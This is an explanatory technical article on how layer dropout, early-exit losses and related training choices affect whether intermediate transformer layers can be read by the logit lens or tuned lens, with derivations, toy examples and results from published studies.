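# Training methods that make intermediate transformer layers readable: layer dropout, early-exit losses and self-speculative decoding

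## What it means for an intermediate layer to be readable

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar processing steps, called layers, in sequence. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and many models with about seven billion parameters have 32. The prediction comes out after the last layer, and ordinary training scores only that prediction. Some training methods also act on the layers in between, either by skipping whole layers at random during training or by also scoring predictions taken from the middle of the stack. Engineers mostly use these methods to make models faster or more robust, but the results also bear on what the middle layers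 of an ordinary model contain and why people can interpret them.

### The residual stream and the output head

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2 the list has 1,600 entries. Each layer then computes another vector of the same length and adds it to the one it received:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $f_l(h_l)$ is what the layer computes from it. The numbering starts at 0, so in a model with $L$ layers, $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and $h_L$ is the vector after the last layer. Inside a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens' vectors, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

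Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has its own vector. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the initial vector and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own.

The output head turns the last vector into a prediction. It has two parts, a final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one row of learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 rows in GPT-2). Multiplying the two gives a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which makes them probabilities:

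$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\big)$$

### The loss at the last layer

During training, the model processes real text, and the training program compares $p$ at each position with the token that came next. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all positions. Researchers often report its exponential, the perplexity, because it is easier to picture. For example, if a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses in natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their mean is 1.39, so the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or 4, the same as if the model had chosen at random among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would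 have a perplexity of 50,257.

Training adjusts the weights of all layers together to lower this number. But the loss depends on the middle layers only through the final vector,

$$h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + \dots + f_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

so two models whose additions come to the same total get the same loss, however different their streams look halfway. The output head, for its part, learns to handle $h_L$ and nothing else. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, a training recipe for faster text generation, give this as their reason for adding a loss on earlier layers.

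A middle vector is also used for more than predicting its own next token. Attention in later layers uses it when the model predicts tokens further on in the text, and layers pass information to each other through it. According to *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from there. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Much of what the stream carries may therefore barely show in the output head's scores.

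### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest way to look at a middle layer is to apply the output head anyway. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this technique as the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

The formula includes the normalisation because the unembedding matrix learned to work on normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) points out. The lens requires no further training. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 is partway through a sentence about GPT-3 and has just reached "an aut". Through the lens, the early layers complete the word as "autoreceptor" and the later ones as "autoregressive", which is correct.

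The logit lens drops every term after $h_l$ from the sum for $h_L$ above, which gives the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. Elhoushi and colleagues note that this is the same as early exit, which means stopping at layer $l$ and skipping the rest.

Setting the later additions to zero is a rather arbitrary choice, though. If those layers always add roughly the same large vector, the output head has come to depend on it, and a reading without it may be nonsense even though the middle layer holds the answer. The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, proposed, corrects for this with a learned adjustment at each layer:

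$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ represents the average of the missing additions, and the matrix $A_l$ can rotate, stretch or mix the dimensions of the stream. Together they make an affine map, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator. Training updates only the translators and leaves the model frozen. The target is the model's own final distribution, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

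A translator trained to predict the true next token could learn regularities of the text that the model itself never uses in its prediction. Training it to match the final layer does not reward learning them. For the largest GPT-2, a translator also has only about 2.6 million parameters per layer, compared with some 80 million for a new unembedding matrix. Belrose and colleagues observed that new matrices trained more slowly and often ended up with worse perplexity.

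### Directly readable, recoverable, usable

People who discuss middle layers often conflate several meanings of "readable". Three properties need separate names because each is tested differently.

A layer is **directly readable** if applying the model's own output head to its vector, a test called the logit lens, gives a sensible next-token prediction. How sensible the prediction is can be scored against the token that came next, by perplexity or accuracy, or against the model's final prediction, by KL divergence or how often the top tokens agree. These two kinds of score can disagree. *TELL-TALE* (2025), a study of layer removal, found that on many tasks an intermediate layer read in this way gave more accurate answers than the last one, but such a layer would score worse against the final prediction because its output differs.

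A prediction is **recoverable** from a layer if a separately trained reader can extract it, whether or not the output head can. The usual test is the tuned lens. Every directly readable prediction is also recoverable, because the lens's translator can leave the layer's vector unchanged, which is how Belrose and colleagues initialize each translator. The reverse does not hold. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses the tuned lens for its measurements because direct readings of middle layers can be unreliable.

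A toy model shows how the two can differ. Its stream has two dimensions, its vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no", and it has no normalisation. The output head takes the first coordinate as the score for "yes" and the second as the score for "no". The final vector is (3, 0) when the right answer is "yes" and (0, 3) when it is "no", so the softmax gives the right answer a probability of 95% in both cases.

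Now suppose that a middle layer already holds the answer, but rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise. That rotation takes $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, so the middle vector is (0, 3) for "yes" and (−3, 0) for "no". The logit lens gives scores of 0 and 3 in one case and −3 and 0 in the other. Both times "no" comes out at 95%. Anyone who looked only at these readings would conclude that the layer cannot yet tell the two cases apart, and if the cases are equally common the perplexity is 4.7, worse than the 2 of a coin toss. A tuned lens with

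$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0$$

turns the vectors back, and the perplexity falls to 1.05. Nothing was missing from the middle layer. It was only facing the wrong way for the output head.

A rotation changes how well the logit lens reads a middle layer only if it happens between that layer and the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. That would rotate the output head too, so the logit lens would read the middle layer exactly as well or as badly as before.

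A layer's output is **usable by later layers** if those layers can still work with it when the layers in between are removed. Because each layer only adds to the stream, an experimenter can test this by setting $f_l$ to zero, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$, and running the remaining layers as usual. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did this to GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the KL divergence from the intact model and the share of top predictions that stayed the same. Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours preserved 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, though deleting the first layer was catastrophic. On the 32-layer model LLaMA-2-7B, *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found that 21 of 31 layers could each be deleted on their own with a perplexity increase of less than 0.5.

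Such figures hold when few layers are removed. *QTALE* (2026) notes that accuracy typically drops significantly once more than about 20% of layers are removed, so a claim that a layer is usable means little without the number of layers removed. A bad result is also ambiguous, because the later layers may be unable to process the vector, or they may process it well but lack something the deleted layer would have added.

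If the experimenter removes every layer after $l$, the removal test becomes the logit lens. When fewer layers are removed, the two tests can give opposite answers, as a longer version of the toy example shows. In one case, the rotated middle vector has length 2 instead of 3, the next layer stretches it to 3, and the last layer turns it back clockwise. Without the stretching layer, the last layer turns (0, 2) into (2, 0) and the model still answers "yes", at 88% instead of 95%; the "no" case works in the same way. The last layer can therefore use the middle layer's vector directly, although the logit lens cannot read it. In the opposite case, the middle vector already faces the right way, the next layer rotates it anticlockwise, and the last layer undoes the rotation. The logit lens can read the middle layer, but without the anticlockwise rotation, the last layer turns (2, 0) into (0, −2)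 and (0, 2) into (2, 0), so the model outputs "yes" for every input.

### What extra training pressure could show

A model that rotated its residual stream at every layer could do the same computation as GPT-2, but the logit lens would fail on it. nostalgebraist raised this possibility in a post and asked why GPT-2 doesn't work that way. The post gives two reasons, neither of which involves the prediction loss.

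One reason is the addition in $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$. A layer that adds nothing leaves the stream's direction unchanged, and changing the direction can require a large addition. In the toy example, a layer that turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) has to add (3, −3), which is longer than either vector. The other reason is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. It favours many small changes over a few big ones, so the stream moves gradually towards its final form. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and nostalgebraist mentions an observation that does not fit it well. In GPT-2, the stream stops resembling the input token almost immediately, after the first layer, whereas the explanation suggests that the resemblance would fade slowly.

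So standard training may put pressure on middle layers to be readable, even though the loss doesn't measure their predictions. Pressure here means the extent to which a training set-up favours weights with some property over weights that predict equally well without it. The loss function doesn't show how strong this pressure is, but one can investigate it by training two models of the same size on the same data and adding a loss on the middle layers of one. If those layers become much more readable and the final prediction is almost as good, then readable solutions of about the same quality were available and ordinary training did not lead to them, which suggests that its own pressure towards readability was weak. If the final prediction becomes clearly worse, then readability competes with something the ordinary loss rewards. If very little changes, ordinary training may already have made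 the middle layers mostly readable, or the added loss may have been too small to matter.

Each property has to be compared separately, because the training methods affect different ones. Layer dropout most directly affects whether later layers can use what they receive, while an early-exit loss affects direct readability. If the extra training greatly improved direct readability but not what a tuned lens can recover, that would mean the ordinary model already had the prediction at that depth, and the training mostly put it in a form the output head could decode.

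## What each training loss asks of a middle layer

Let $C(h)$ be the cross-entropy loss when the output head is applied directly to the vector $h$. The ordinary training loss is $C(h_L)$, and the loss of the logit lens at layer $l$ is $C(h_l)$. A training method favors directly readable middle layers to the extent that it pushes $C(h_l)$ down. Ordinary training, layer dropout and exit losses differ greatly in how strongly they do this, and the formulas alone explain much of the difference.

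### The ordinary loss leaves the format open

Together, the layers from $l$ onwards compute some function $R_l$ that turns $h_l$ into $h_L$. The ordinary loss is therefore $C(R_l(h_l))$. Take any reversible transformation $T$, such as a rotation. If the earlier layers produced $T(h_l)$ instead, and the later layers first undid $T$ and then carried on as before, the loss would stay the same:

$$C\big(R_l(T^{-1}(T(h_l)))\big) = C\big(R_l(h_l)\big)$$

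So a middle layer may use any format that the layers after it can undo. The toy model with the quarter-turn was one example.

Real layers have less freedom than this, because they cannot compute every transformation and because applying $T$ and undoing it takes up capacity they could use for something else. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) looked for rotation between the layers of a small image transformer. It compared each layer's vectors with those of the final layer using cosine similarity, which rotation changes, and a second measure that ignores rotation. The two measures gave similar results, so there was probably little rotation, which the paper attributes to the residual connection. But in the version trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the vectors of distant layers were almost at right angles, so a model can avoid rotating its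 stream and still have early vectors that are very different from the final one.

### The gradient at a middle layer

The residual connection does create some pressure towards the output head's format, and the gradient shows how. Let $h_l$ now stand for the vectors of all token positions at once, and let $J_l$ be the Jacobian of layer $l$, the matrix that gives the change in each entry of $f_l(h_l)$ for a small change in each entry of $h_l$. Since $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$, a small change $\delta$ in $h_l$ becomes a change of $(I + J_l)\,\delta$ in $h_{l+1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Applying the chain rule layer by layer, with gradients as row vectors, gives

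$$\frac{\partial C(h_L)}{\partial h_l} = g\,(I + J_{L-1})(I + J_{L-2})\cdots(I + J_l), \qquad g = \frac{\partial C(h_L)}{\partial h_L}$$

With two layers left, multiplying out the brackets gives

$$g + g J_{L-1} + g J_{L-2} + g J_{L-1} J_{L-2}$$

The first term is the final layer's gradient, unchanged. It is present however many layers remain, because one can always pick $I$ from every bracket. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived this for image networks with residual connections (ResNets) and tested the effect of weakening the direct path. In a network with 54 residual blocks, halving the signal on every skip connection multiplies the first term by $0.5^{54}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. Training then failed. When they also halved what the blocks added, the network trained, but its test error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the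 original.

The direction of $g$ matters here. Leaving aside the final normalisation, for a position whose correct next token is $y$,

$$-g = u_y - \sum_v p_v u_v$$

where $u_v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $v$ and $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to it. A step along $-g$ moves the vector towards the row for the correct token and away from the rows of tokens that the model wrongly favoured. The identity path therefore pushes every layer, the third as much as the thirtieth, in the output head's own format. It also concerns only the position's own next token. Positions influence each other only through attention, which is part of the Jacobians.

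The other terms can outweigh the identity path. In the toy model, the middle vector for "yes" is (0, 3), and the last layer rotates it clockwise to (3, 0). The identity path pushes the middle vector by about (0.05, −0.05), which raises the score for "yes" and lowers the score for "no". The path through the last layer's Jacobian adds about (0, 0.09). The total is about (0.05, 0.05), so training raises the middle layer's score for "no" even though the correct answer is "yes", because the last layer turns that coordinate into evidence for "yes".

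With $n$ layers left, there are $2^n$ terms, one for each path that goes through some layers and skips the others. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) measured how much each path length contributes in a trained 110-layer ResNet. The gradient along a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, but very few paths are short, so most of the gradient at the first layer came along paths 10 to 34 layers deep. These are short for a network of this size, but only one path, the identity path, skips every layer, so it is a steady but small part of the gradient that a layer far from the output receives. A layer near the output receives fewer other terms.

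### The argument for iterative refinement

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, argue that ordinary training pushes each layer to improve the prediction a little. Their argument starts at the last layer. If its addition is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$C(h_L) \approx C(h_{L-1}) + f_{L-1}(h_{L-1}) \cdot \nabla C(h_{L-1})$$

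Expanding $C(h_{L-1})$ in the same way, and so on back to layer $l$, gives

$$C(h_L) \approx C(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} f_j(h_j) \cdot \nabla C(h_j)$$

Here $\nabla C(h_j)$ is the gradient of the logit lens loss, which is the loss from reading $h_j$ directly, without the later layers. A dot product is negative when the layer's addition points at least partly in a direction that lowers this loss. Training lowers the left-hand side, which it can do by making each dot product on the right more negative. Each layer then acts rather like a gradient descent step that updates the vector to reduce the logit lens loss.

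Jastrzębski and colleagues found that, in four kinds of image network, the cosine between a block's addition and the gradient of the loss was negative on average for every block, most clearly in the later ones. When they attached the final classifier after each block in the last group, accuracy rose gradually with each block. Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on the language model Pythia 6.9B. At every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, and almost always further below zero than chance would explain, but its size never exceeded 0.05. The square of a cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other vector. At most about 0.25% of the squared length of a layer's addition therefore lay along the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which leaves room for the layers to do much else.

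The approximation also fails when a layer adds a large vector. For "yes" in the toy model, the loss at the middle layer is 3.05, the last layer adds (3, −3), and the dot product is −5.72. The formula predicts a final loss of −2.67, but cross-entropy can't be negative, and the true value is 0.05. In two of the four image networks, the first few blocks changed the vector by up to twice its length, so the argument barely applies to them. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks mostly build new representations and later ones mostly refine them.

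Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed a related view, without reference to the loss, that successive layers in a group estimate the same set of features. The first layer gives a rough estimate and the rest improve it, so the difference between a feature's value at any layer in the group and its final value averages zero. In a 50-layer ResNet, the average difference was close to zero in three of four groups, and the spread of the differences shrank with depth. If a whole transformer worked this way, the additions after any layer would average to zero and the tuned lens would not need its vector $b_l$. That does not seem to hold in general, since Belrose and colleagues found that direct readings of GPT-Neo-2.7B systematically favoured certain tokens until the very end of the network.

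### Why a layer can refine the prediction and still be unreadable

The first-order argument concerns what a layer adds, whereas the logit lens decodes the whole vector. If the initial prediction is bad enough, the middle layers can be unreadable even when every layer improves the prediction by the same amount. Suppose a model with GPT-2's vocabulary starts from uniform guessing, with a loss of 10.8, and its layers lower $C(h_l)$ in equal steps to a final loss of 3. Halfway through, the loss is 6.9, a perplexity of about 1,000, compared with 20 at the end.

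The vector also contains much that is unrelated to the next token. The final normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, so a large component with no direct effect on the output head's scores still shrinks them all and flattens the prediction. In Pythia 12B, for example, Belrose and colleagues found that one early layer introduces two dimensions that vary so much they dominate the statistics of the stream. Even without those two dimensions, the pattern of variation drifted with depth. In general, it often changes sharply at the last layer, the only one whose vector the output head was trained to decode.

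A middle layer may also do work that does not yet improve the next-token prediction. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a layer's vector whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The classifiers were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers build features and that later layers turn them into predictions. This would correspond to the Jacobian terms in the gradient, which reward a layer for what its addition lets later layers compute.

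Jiang and colleagues assume that weight decay leads a trained transformer to move its vectors along a shortest path, as defined in optimal transport theory. Under this assumption, they prove that each layer is more similar to the last layer than the previous layer is. This resembles nostalgebraist's explanation of why the logit lens works on GPT-2. They note that real networks may not meet the assumption exactly, and the theorem doesn't establish how similar a middle layer is to the last one.

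### Layer dropout

Layer dropout multiplies each layer's addition by a random number $m_l$, which is 0 with probability $q$ (the drop rate) and 1 otherwise:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + m_l f_l(h_l)$$

A list of zeros and ones, $m = (m_0, \dots, m_{L-1})$, picks out a sub-network. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, who introduced the technique for image networks, describe it as training $2^L$ networks that share their weights, with one of them sampled and updated at each step. The loss is the average over all of them:

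$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[C(h_L(m))\big] = \sum_m q^{\,k(m)}(1-q)^{L-k(m)}\; C(h_L(m))$$

Here $k(m)$ is the number of missing layers. Huang and colleagues drew one list per batch and scaled down each layer's addition at test time. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a separate list for each sequence and divides the remaining additions by $1-q$ during training, so that the average addition matches that of the full model.

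Only sub-networks without any of the layers after $l$ contain the term that matters for the logit lens at layer $l$, and they are rare. One of the language models that Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, trained had 16 layers and a drop rate of 0.2. That gives 65,536 sub-networks. An average pass uses 12.8 layers, and the full model appears in only 2.8% of passes. For the vector that comes out of a given layer, counting the layers from 1 to 16, the probabilities are:

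| Vector after layer | Next layer missing | All later layers missing, so that the output head reads the vector directly |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 20% |
| 14 | 20% | 4% |
| 12 | 20% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.00026% |

Layer 9 is skipped in one pass out of five, but layers 9 to 16 are all skipped in only $0.2^8$ of passes, or about 2.6 in a million. Layer dropout therefore strongly encourages vectors that later layers can use when some layers in between are skipped. It encourages directly readable vectors only near the end of the stack.

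Greff and colleagues point out that each layer has to work even when the layer that normally supplies its input is removed. If one layer rotates the stream and a later one undoes the rotation, the pair works when both are present (64% of passes) or both are missing (4%), and fails in the other 32%. But a gradual change of format can survive dropped layers. Suppose the last eight layers share the clockwise quarter-turn of the toy model, with 11.25 degrees each. If two of them are missing, the final vector is 22.5 degrees off, and the model still gives the right answer a probability of 84% when that answer is "yes" and 98% when it is "no". The vector that enters those eight layers is exactly as unreadable as before.

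Hayou and Ayed (2021), in *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They approximate the loss of a ResNet with layer dropout as

$$\text{loss of the average network} + \frac{1}{2L}\sum_l q_l(1-q_l)\,s_l$$

The average network includes every layer but multiplies each layer's addition by the probability of keeping that layer. The quantity $s_l$ grows with the square of the change in the output when only layer $l$ is removed. Dropout therefore penalizes the network for depending too much on any one layer. The factor $q_l(1-q_l)$ is 0.16 at a drop rate of 0.2 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 0.5. The penalty has no term for reading a middle vector directly. It is also a second-order approximation around the full network, so it is unreliable when half the layers are missing.

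The drop rates determine how rare long gaps are. With a uniform rate of 0.5, which Fan and colleagues recommend for getting very small models at inference, the last eight of 16 layers are all missing in 0.4% of passes. Huang and colleagues preferred a rate that rises steadily with depth, to 0.5 at the last layer. Their rule removes the last eight layers together in about 0.05% of passes. That is some 180 times as often as with a uniform rate of 0.2, although the average number of missing layers is only 4.25, compared with 3.2. A rate that rises this way, which LayerSkip also uses, therefore pushes middle layers noticeably harder to be directly readable than a uniform 0.2 does.

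### Exit losses

An exit loss puts $C(h_l)$ into the training objective itself. With a shared head, the general form is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, C(h_l), \qquad w_l \ge 0$$

Ordinary training sets $w_L$ to 1 and all other weights to 0. Jiang and colleagues give every layer the same weight, $1/L$, and call this aligned training. LayerSkip gives later layers more weight. In a 16-layer model with equal weights, the direct reading after layer 8 gets 6.25% of the weight in the loss, about 24,000 times its share under layer dropout at a rate of 0.2.

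The gradient at a middle layer changes accordingly. If $G_l$ is the gradient of the whole sum at $h_l$, then

$$G_l = w_l\,\nabla C(h_l) + G_{l+1}(I + J_l)$$

The first term involves no later layers. It acts on the entire vector, including everything earlier layers have written, and penalises any rotation, offset or oversized component that interferes with the readout. The second is the familiar term that comes back through later layers, and a format that suits those layers can still influence it. An early layer also receives the gradients of all later exits through the identity path.

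When the head is shared, training can reduce this loss in two ways, because it updates both the head and the layers. The middle layers' outputs can move towards the format the head can decode, or the head can become better at decoding middle layers. Either change makes the middle layers directly readable, but the second may make the head worse at decoding the last layer's vector, which is the only one an ordinary head is trained to decode.

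With separate heads, each exit $l$ has its own unembedding matrix $W_l$. Again leaving normalisation aside, replacing $h_l$ by $A h_l$ and $W_l$ by $W_l A^{-1}$ gives exactly the same scores for any invertible matrix $A$:

$$(W_l A^{-1})(A h_l) = W_l h_l$$

The exit's loss therefore doesn't depend on the format, as long as the exit's own head can decode it. In the toy model, a separate head for the middle layer could learn the quarter-turn and reach a loss of 0.05 without any change to the layer. Training with separate heads encourages predictions that each head can extract. These predictions are close to what a tuned lens could recover, though a separate head is more flexible than the lens because it can learn a new row for every token.

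Neither kind of exit loss removes layers during training. Each exit reads its vector after all the earlier layers have run, so the loss does not directly train later layers to work when earlier ones are skipped. A shared head may help indirectly, because the part of the stream it reads has to keep the same format across layers. But layers can also pass features through parts of the stream that barely affect the output head's scores, and an exit loss does little to make those features robust to skipped layers.

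### Predictions for the experiments

If these derivations capture the main effects, each method should improve different properties:

| Training method | Usable by later layers when some are removed | Directly readable | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer dropout | Much better, mainly when the missing layers are scattered | Better only near the end of the stack, unless drop rates are high there | Little direct effect |
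| Exit loss, shared head | Little direct effect | Much better at every layer that has a loss | At least as good as the direct reading |
| Exit loss, separate heads | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Better, at least for the layer's own head |

With layer dropout, a model's performance should depend on which layers are missing as well as how many. In the 16-layer example, at least eight layers are missing in about 0.7% of passes, but only the last eight are missing in fewer than one pass in two million. A model trained this way should therefore perform better with every second layer removed than with an exit halfway up.

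Adding an exit loss with a shared head should also help distinguish three accounts of ordinary training. If the middle layers already hold the prediction in another format, only the logit lens should improve much. If ordinary training already pushes strongly toward iterative refinement, the logit lens should be nearly as good as the tuned lens even without the exit loss. If the middle layers are still building features and don't yet hold the prediction, the exit loss would have to move computation to earlier layers, so the tuned lens should improve too, but the final prediction would probably get somewhat worse.

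Each account may be correct at a different depth. Jastrzębski and colleagues and Lad and colleagues both conclude that the network builds features in earlier layers and refines predictions in later ones. If so, the same exit loss should do more harm when applied a quarter of the way through the network than three quarters of the way through.

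## Experiments that drop layers at random during training

Layer dropout began as a way to train very deep image networks. Huang and colleagues wanted a network that is short during training, so that each step takes less computation and gradients reach the early layers, but deep at test time. They raised the drop rate with depth, up to 0.5 at the last layer, so an average step used about 40 of the 54 residual blocks in a 110-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, layer dropout cut the training time from 20.7 hours to 15.1 and the test error from 6.41% to 5.25%. A 1,202-layer network had an error of 6.67% under ordinary training, worse than the 110-layer one, but 4.91% with layer dropout.

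The gain in accuracy depended on the data. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, layer dropout gave a slightly higher error than ordinary training, both after 90 passes through the data (23.38% against 23.06%) and after 120 (21.98% against 21.78%). Huang and colleagues thought a larger network might still benefit. But the results also fit a simpler explanation, that layer dropout mostly reduced overfitting on CIFAR-10, where the network saw the same 45,000 images 500 times.

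### LayerDrop and Progressive Layer Dropping

Fan and colleagues applied the idea to transformers for a different purpose, which was to train one model and then cut it to whatever depth a user needed. They trained a 16-layer language model with a drop rate of 0.2 on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million tokens. With all its layers, the model had a test perplexity of 18.3, compared with 18.7 for the same design trained without layer dropout. After they deleted every second layer, the remaining eight had a validation perplexity of 20.78 with no further training, and fine-tuning lowered it only to 20.56. The remaining layers could therefore already work with inputs that lacked half of the usual additions from earlier layers.

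An eight-layer model trained from scratch did worse than this cut-down model. Fan and colleagues also removed layers from a model trained without layer dropout and report that it "performs poorly", but they show that comparison only as a curve.

Which layers they removed mattered a great deal. Deleting the first or last half of the stack was particularly harmful. Deleting every second layer worked well enough that neither a search over combinations of eight layers nor a learned choice did much better. Deleting the last half is the same as exiting after layer 8, which almost never happens during training when each layer is dropped at a rate of 0.2. The result fits the prediction that such a model copes better with scattered gaps than with an early exit. Fan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that without its last layers the model cannot turn its vectors into scores for the vocabulary.

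They also cut a 12-layer RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words, to six layers. It scored 82.9% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 82.3% for a six-layer model trained from scratch. Here they fine-tuned the shortened model on each task, so the result shows less about what the layers could do before fine-tuning.

Zhang and He (2020), in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, applied layer dropout to BERT. At first, training either diverged or settled on poor solutions. They traced much of the problem to where BERT normalises. It normalises the residual stream after each addition, and in deep versions the gradients of the lower layers became very small. When Zhang and He instead normalised only the input to each layer's computation, not the stream itself, they could drop half the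 layers during training with only a modest rise in the loss. The upper layers also produced increasingly similar vectors as training went on, which they interpret as iterative refinement.

Their schedule drops no layers at the start and then raises the drop rates, with higher rates for later layers, so that the 12-layer model uses about nine layers on average. After 186 passes through the training text, the model scored 83.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 82.1 for the ordinary BERT. But the model also used the new normalisation and a learning rate ten times higher. With those two changes alone it scored 82.6, and with layers also dropped at a fixed rate it scored 82.7. Most of the benefit of dropping layers therefore came from the schedule.

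### Layer dropout when each text appears once

Modern language models usually see each training text only once, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi et al., September 2026) studied layer dropout in this setting, with more than 2,400 training runs on models of 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Most of the comparisons use 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 5 billion tokens for the smallest model and 160 billion for the largest.

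With $m_l$ as the random zero or one from before, and a separate drop rate $q_l$ for each layer, their scaled update is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \frac{m_l}{1-q_l}\, f_l(h_l)$$

At a dropout rate of 0.2, a layer that is kept adds 1.25 times its usual vector to make up for the times when it is dropped and adds nothing. Without this correction, the layers of a model trained at a rate of 0.5 would add about twice as much at inference as they did on average in training. According to Elhoushi and colleagues, the public code for LayerDrop and LayerSkip does not make this correction in training or at inference.

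The scaling also makes it easier to compare drop rates fairly, because it keeps the size of the vectors from changing with the drop rate. Each rate would otherwise have needed its own tuning, but the learning rate, weight decay and batch size that worked best for one rate worked about equally well for most others. The best learning rate and weight decay were lower at very high drop rates, so those runs may not have had ideal settings.

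The correction keeps the average of the multiplier $m_l/(1-q_l)$ at 1, but its variance is $q_l/(1-q_l)$, which rises from 0.25 at a drop rate of 0.2 to 4 at a rate of 0.8. At 0.99, the highest rate in the study, a surviving layer adds 100 times its usual vector.

Layer dropout can skip a layer's attention and feed-forward steps together or separately. At a rate of 0.1, skipping whole layers raised the validation loss by 3.18% in the 271M model and 2.84% in the 503M model, while skipping the two steps independently raised it by 3.61% and 3.03%. These differences may be too small to support a firm ranking. In a later comparison, the same uniform rate of 0.1 raised the loss by only 1.62% and 1.48% over the same baselines. Elhoushi and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. One possible reason is that the earlier runs skipped a layer for the whole batch at once, which they found to be worse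 than choosing which layers to skip separately for each sequence.

### Which layers to drop, and when

All these costs come from a constant drop rate. The schedule that Elhoushi and colleagues recommend instead raises the rate with depth and lowers it over the course of training:

$$q_{l,t} = q_{\max}\cdot\frac{l}{L-1}\cdot\left(1-\frac{t}{T-1}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the number of steps. The first layer is always present, and the last one starts with the rate $q_{\max}$. By the final step, nothing is missing. Averaged over depth and time, the rate is $q_{\max}/4$, which is also the share of computation saved, leaving aside the embedding and unembedding. For the 906M model, whose validation loss was 1.953 without dropout, the change in loss was:

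| Computation saved | Same rate everywhere | Rising with depth, constant over time | Rising with depth and over time | Rising with depth, falling over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.54% | +0.42% | +1.34% | −0.06% |
| 10% | +1.26% | +1.01% | +3.15% | +0.10% |
| 20% | +2.82% | +2.34% | +7.04% | +1.55% |

How dropout rates change during training has a much larger effect than how they vary across layers. Rates that rise during training, as in Zhang and He's method, performed worst at every level of saving. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that early noise helps the model explore and that it can settle into a good solution once the noise fades. They also compare the falling schedule to gradually growing a network. Another, simpler reason may be that the falling schedule ends by training the full network, which is what validation measures, while the rising schedule ends with the most layers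 missing.

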